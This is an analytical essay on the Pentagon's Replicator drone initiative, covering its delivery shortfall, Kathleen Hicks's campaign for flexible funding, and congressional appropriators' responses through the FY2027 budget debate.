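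Evidence from after Hicks left office suggests that Replicator probably missed its target of delivering "multiple thousands" of systems by the end of August 2025. A former military official at DIU, whom Hicks and Sherman cite, said that month that "hundreds" had reached the forces by the time he left in June. Thousands more were on contract, but he said they were still coming off the assembly line. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, manufacturers had to deliver more than a thousand systems in about two months, after delivering fewer than a thousand in the previous year. Production speeds up as factories gain experience, but probably not by that much.

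The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Replicator had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division of Special Operations Command, and cited delays as one reason. Hicks and Sherman do not accept that the initiative fell short, but say they lack the information to judge. They mention that wind and wildfires in California interrupted production in early 2025 at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade 600. More than half of the planned systems were to come from that company, so even a short stoppage could have delayed reaching the planned total.

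Funding may also have contributed to the delay. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote in April 2025 that Replicator had spent $500 million. That matches the first year's budget, which suggests that little of the second year's money had reached manufacturers five months before the deadline.

In November 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Pentagon had not answered its questions about the total value of Replicator contracts. The next month, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific said the initiative was "very much alive", but gave no delivery figure that Hicks and Sherman could quote in their June 2026 account. Their most recent count is still the "hundreds" that the former DIU official gave a year earlier, though they acknowledge that the force may have reached the original goal since then.

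## Hicks's case to Congress for flexible funding

Hicks wanted Congress to let the Pentagon fund new technology faster than the annual budget allowed. She seldom pressed for this directly, because Senate appropriators thought the department already had plenty of freedom and used too little of it. She planned to get results under the existing rules first and then ask for more trust.

### Why she thought the budget was too slow

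In 2021 Hicks asked Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, to map the route that new technology takes through the Pentagon. The map showed several valleys of death, and officials listed more than 40 barriers to innovation. When Hicks met companies and young Space Force officers in California in April 2022, she noticed that she was no longer hearing new problems. She came to see the gap between prototype and mass production as the worst of these valleys, and the one where enough money could sustain a whole new industry.

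Hicks and Sherman argue that a two-year process of planning, budgeting and appropriating is too slow when China's military is modernizing so quickly. Late appropriations add to the delay. By their count, the Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total under continuing resolutions since 2011.

Hicks used a different measure in November 2023. *Hicks* (Garamone, 2023) quotes her estimate that nearly 11 years of stopgaps had set modernization back by "about four years' worth of progress." The estimate seems to count almost all time under a stopgap as lost, which is too pessimistic for established programs such as those GAO reviewed. But a six-month stopgap can delay a new drone with no budget line by six months, so her complaint is most convincing for the kind of system she wanted to buy.

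Hicks's top requests to Congress were on-time appropriations and more freedom in using them. Most appropriators rejected the request for more freedom. Her advisers on congressional affairs warned that lawmakers would not be persuaded until the department had made the best use of the powers it already had.

### The experimentation reserve and the budgeting commission

As one remedy, Hicks backed the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve (RDER), a central fund for experiments useful to more than one service. Proposals competed for a place in it, and the most promising got a higher budget priority than a single service might have given them. The Pentagon requested $687 million for RDER in FY2024 and $450 million in FY2025.

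Of the first 23 projects that RDER tested in the field, nine were mature enough to move to the services for further development and production. Hicks and Sherman present that 39% rate as a success, but they give no comparable rate for the services' own prototypes. Projects that move to a service also need a production budget. In July 2023, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had not fully budgeted for producing and maintaining the successful projects, and it chose to fund such experiments through the services instead. If the committee was right, RDER's successful prototypes still faced the funding gap between prototype and production that worried Hicks most.

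Congress had meanwhile created a 14-member commission to examine the Pentagon's budget process. Its final report, published on 6 March 2024, made 28 recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations* (2024) lists them all, and several address her complaints:

- The Pentagon could begin a new start under a continuing resolution if the president had requested it and both chambers, or their appropriators, had approved it.
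- Officials could shift a limited amount between research and procurement accounts when a weapon moved from development to production.
- The limits above which a reprogramming needs approval would rise in line with the growth of each account since FY2003.
- The Pentagon could carry up to 5% of its operating and personnel money into the next year.

The second item would have helped most with the gap between prototype and production, because a team that finished testing early could have spent leftover research money on a first production run.

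Hicks welcomed the commission's work. When its interim report appeared in August 2023, Defense Daily reported that she ordered the department to adopt whatever it could in the near term. She responded to the final report by promising to evaluate the new recommendations "in close cooperation with Congress", but Breaking Defense noted that she did not endorse any of them individually. That same day, the department published its plan for carrying out 13 interim recommendations. The commission's vice chair, Ellen Lord, told reporters that Hicks had shown a keen interest and had already set up a task force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

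Her caution may have been tactical. Congress was two weeks from releasing the FY2024 defense act, which would contain the first money for Replicator, and the commission's chairman admitted that appropriators might not like the proposals on stopgaps and carryover. Either way, she publicly committed to the changes the Pentagon could make alone, but not to those that would have taken power from Congress.

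In the FY2025 authorization act, Congress later ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to oversee the recommendations. It also went further than the commission, at least for a year, by accepting a new start in the FY2025 full-year continuing act if it appeared in only one chamber's bill. The commission had wanted approval from both chambers.

### The Senate appropriators' objection

A month before Hicks announced Replicator, Senate appropriators wrote in Senate Report 118-81 (27 July 2023) that blanket authority for new starts outside the normal budget review "would undermine the constitutional authority of the Congress" over taxpayers' money. They also argued that the department didn't need that authority.

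As evidence, they cited the Pentagon's requests from FY2020 to FY2022 to begin 39 new programs in the middle of a fiscal year. All four committees approved 25 in full, and only seven lacked explicit approval from appropriators. The committees usually gave a first answer on the big summer reprogramming package within 35 days and settled ten of eleven end-of-year requests within two weeks.

The department had left much of its existing authority unused:

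| Authority | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| General transfers, FY2022 money | $6.0 billion | $2.03 billion by May 2023 |
| Rapid acquisition, over three years | $1.95 billion | $83.7 million |

Rapid acquisition authority lets the Pentagon pay for urgent operational needs without a reprogramming request. Officials had used about 4% of it.

These figures are evidence against the charge that Congress routinely blocks new ideas, but they are less useful for judging delay. The approval rate covers only the requests that officials filed, and an official who expects a long fight over a small drone may never file one. Thirteen requests a year is not many for a department of that size. A high ceiling on transfers also helps little if officials will not give up money from their own programs, and a drone meant to deter a future war may not qualify for rapid acquisition. Still, the committee had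 found a weakness in Hicks's case, since the department could hardly claim to have exhausted its options.

The senators also worried about waste. The Pentagon had never passed a full financial audit, and they saw many of the existing controls as a response to earlier mismanagement. They cited rapid acquisition programs that had gone badly. Under one, the Navy had planned to receive five extra-large uncrewed submarines by January 2023, but it had received none by July. The program was more than three years late and at least $242 million, or 64%, over its original estimate. The committee conceded that such cases did not rule out faster methods, and it recommended raising some of the reprogramming limits. But it objected to spreading the power to buy weapons among offices such as DIU, because it thought the services made quicker and sounder decisions.

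The joint statement on the final FY2024 act, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), gave the Senate committee's report language the same weight as its own unless it noted otherwise. The statement also urged caution about loosening financial controls while the Pentagon was still failing audits.

Some of the distrust predated Hicks's tenure. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration moved defense money to pay for barriers on the Mexican border without the committees' approval. Lawmakers learned from these transfers that a future administration might ignore the custom of waiting for approval. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the transfers made some appropriators especially hostile to requests for flexibility. Even if Hicks briefed the committees often, any power they gave her would also pass to her successors.

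### The House and DIU's colorless money

House appropriators were more willing to experiment. Their defense subcommittee, under California Republican Ken Calvert, proposed a $1 billion "hedge portfolio" managed by DIU for FY2024. Part of DIU's money was "colorless," meaning it was not tied to one type of account. Congress granted that freedom on the promise that DIU would be open with appropriators about how it used the money.

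Hicks did not campaign for the fund in public. She was worried about the Senate, and the Pentagon had a rule of not lobbying against its own budget request, which did not include the fund. The two chambers agreed on $983 million for DIU as a whole, 5% less than the House had proposed. That was still far more than the DIU entry in the Pentagon's FY2025 request, which was published the week before the act and listed about $110 million.

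Calvert was willing to give this freedom to one office with a clear job and a duty to report back, but not to the whole Pentagon. In the House debate on the FY2024 bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2023), he said the department would get no "blank checks" and that his subcommittee had refused to fund requests that were poorly justified or premature. The Senate committee preferred to leave buying to the services. Replicator accommodated both preferences because the services ran the programs and DIU coordinated them.

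### The speech of August 2024

Hicks made her most direct appeal on 7 August 2024, at the industry conference where she had announced Replicator a year earlier. She promised "more bridges and express lanes" over the valleys of death, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says* (2024). She thanked Congress for its bipartisan support, then complained about the effort it had taken.

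The department had given nearly 40 briefings on Capitol Hill about Replicator since the previous October, almost one a week, though the initiative took only 0.059% of its budget. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon No. 2 Hicks defends her Replicator drone initiative after Hill scrutiny* quoted Hicks as saying that "Congressional trust will need to substantially expand" if the country was to change its defense quickly enough. She said such close attention was not "scalable" across everything the department was trying to do.

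The arithmetic supports Hicks's case up to a point. At 40 briefings for every $500 million, an $850 billion budget would require 68,000 briefings. But most of the budget doesn't need briefings at that rate because it comes with published budget lines and written justifications, and Replicator had neither when it began. If the briefings were evenly spaced, about twenty had taken place by the time officials first named specific systems to Senate staff in March 2024. Fuller answers the previous autumn might have made some of them unnecessary.

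She also defended RDER. The week before, Senate appropriators had proposed cutting it and moving the money to Replicator. Hicks opposed this, even though Replicator was her own initiative, because she thought the Pentagon needed RDER to find out which systems were ready for mass production. She cited a Marine Corps targeting system that she said RDER had brought forward by five years. Shyu, who ran RDER, said four years at the same conference, according to a summary by the Naval Postgraduate School (2024). RDER had received only a fraction of its promised funding, which Shyu blamed on late budgets.

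The senators' proposal was partly good news for Hicks. Their committee wanted to give Replicator more money, a year after warning the Pentagon against new initiatives outside the normal budget.

### Whether a small success brought larger sums

Hicks expected Replicator to lead to much more spending on autonomy through other programs. In March 2024 she said that the larger investment to come "is not about Replicator" but about what the services could do once Replicator had lowered the barriers. By August she was predicting that attritable systems would appear in the services' ordinary budgets the following year.

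Larger sums followed in the reconciliation act of July 2025, which raised DIU's flexible funding from $1 billion to $2 billion. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, whose work Hicks and Sherman cite, found at least $7.7 billion in the act for "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. One of the analysts was Michael Horowitz, who had helped Hicks plan Replicator. Hicks and Sherman estimate that $4 billion to $8 billion of the act's money expanded the kinds of systems in Replicator's first round. They base this on their knowledge of which budget lines had funded that round, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

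The best evidence that Replicator helped comes from Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee. In April 2025 he called it "an opening move" and proposed spending $5 billion a year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also praised Replicator to Congress that June, though his administration had rejected many of its predecessor's projects.

But Congress passed the act eight weeks before Replicator's deadline, and as of June only hundreds of the promised thousands of systems had reached the forces, so lawmakers can't have been rewarding a finished success. They may have been impressed by the idea or by the speed of the first contracts. The act also provided money outside the annual appropriations bills, so it did not depend on the trust of the appropriators Hicks had spent so long briefing.

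The Pentagon's next requests were larger, including $13.4 billion for autonomy in FY2026, which it showed as a separate category for the first time, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The request included $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. Without an earlier total, it is impossible to say how much of this was growth. The category is much broader than Replicator because it covers uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft in general, not just cheap ones. Congress funds the programs in this category separately, as it does those in the AI total.

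For FY2027 the administration requested nearly $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had taken over Replicator, more than fifty times Replicator's two-year budget. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in April that most of the DAWG money was to come through another reconciliation bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, the total defense request of $1.45 trillion included $350 billion in reconciliation funding.

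Leading appropriators disliked the method. Senator Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called it a "terrible risk", according to Defense One (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* quotes a statement by Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense subcommittee, that regular appropriations were "the right way" to meet the military's needs.

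None of the congressional spending bills included the reconciliation money, so Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) listed DAWG's $54.6 billion among the biggest losses. The House Appropriations Committee provided $1 billion for the group and another $1.4 billion for the task force that had absorbed Replicator's second round, which focused on defenses against drones. The $1 billion may be everything the administration requested for the group through the normal process. In April the acting comptroller described a request of $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and adding the House's $1 billion gives exactly $54.6 billion.

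The Senate's bill moved nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into regular appropriations and named drones among its priorities, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress depended on "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases," not one-time infusions alone. Hicks had made much the same complaint about Congress.

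The two chambers had not settled the FY2027 appropriations by late November 2026, almost two months into the fiscal year. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense subcommittee, thought Congress was out of time for a reconciliation bill. Without one, DAWG will get only a small part of its request. But even the House's $1 billion would be twice Replicator's planned annual spending.

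War is a more obvious reason than Replicator for the rising interest in drones. When Hicks announced the initiative in 2023, Russia and Ukraine were only beginning to build attritable systems in large numbers. Later, Russia, Ukraine and Iran were each making tens of thousands a month, and members of Congress could see the results on the news. The war with Iran came too late to explain the 2025 act, but it had begun by the time the Pentagon presented its FY2027 request. American forces were by then using a drone modeled on an Iranian one. Senate appropriators cited the military's operations in 2026 as proof that it was too slow at buying new technology and learning from modern battlefields.

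The new administration also had its own reasons to spend. Hegseth ordered a push for "drone dominance" in July 2025, and that November the Army said it wanted at least a million drones within two to three years. Replicator probably made these plans easier to carry out, because it had given the services contracts, trained units and suppliers to build on. But Congress probably would not have ignored drones without it.
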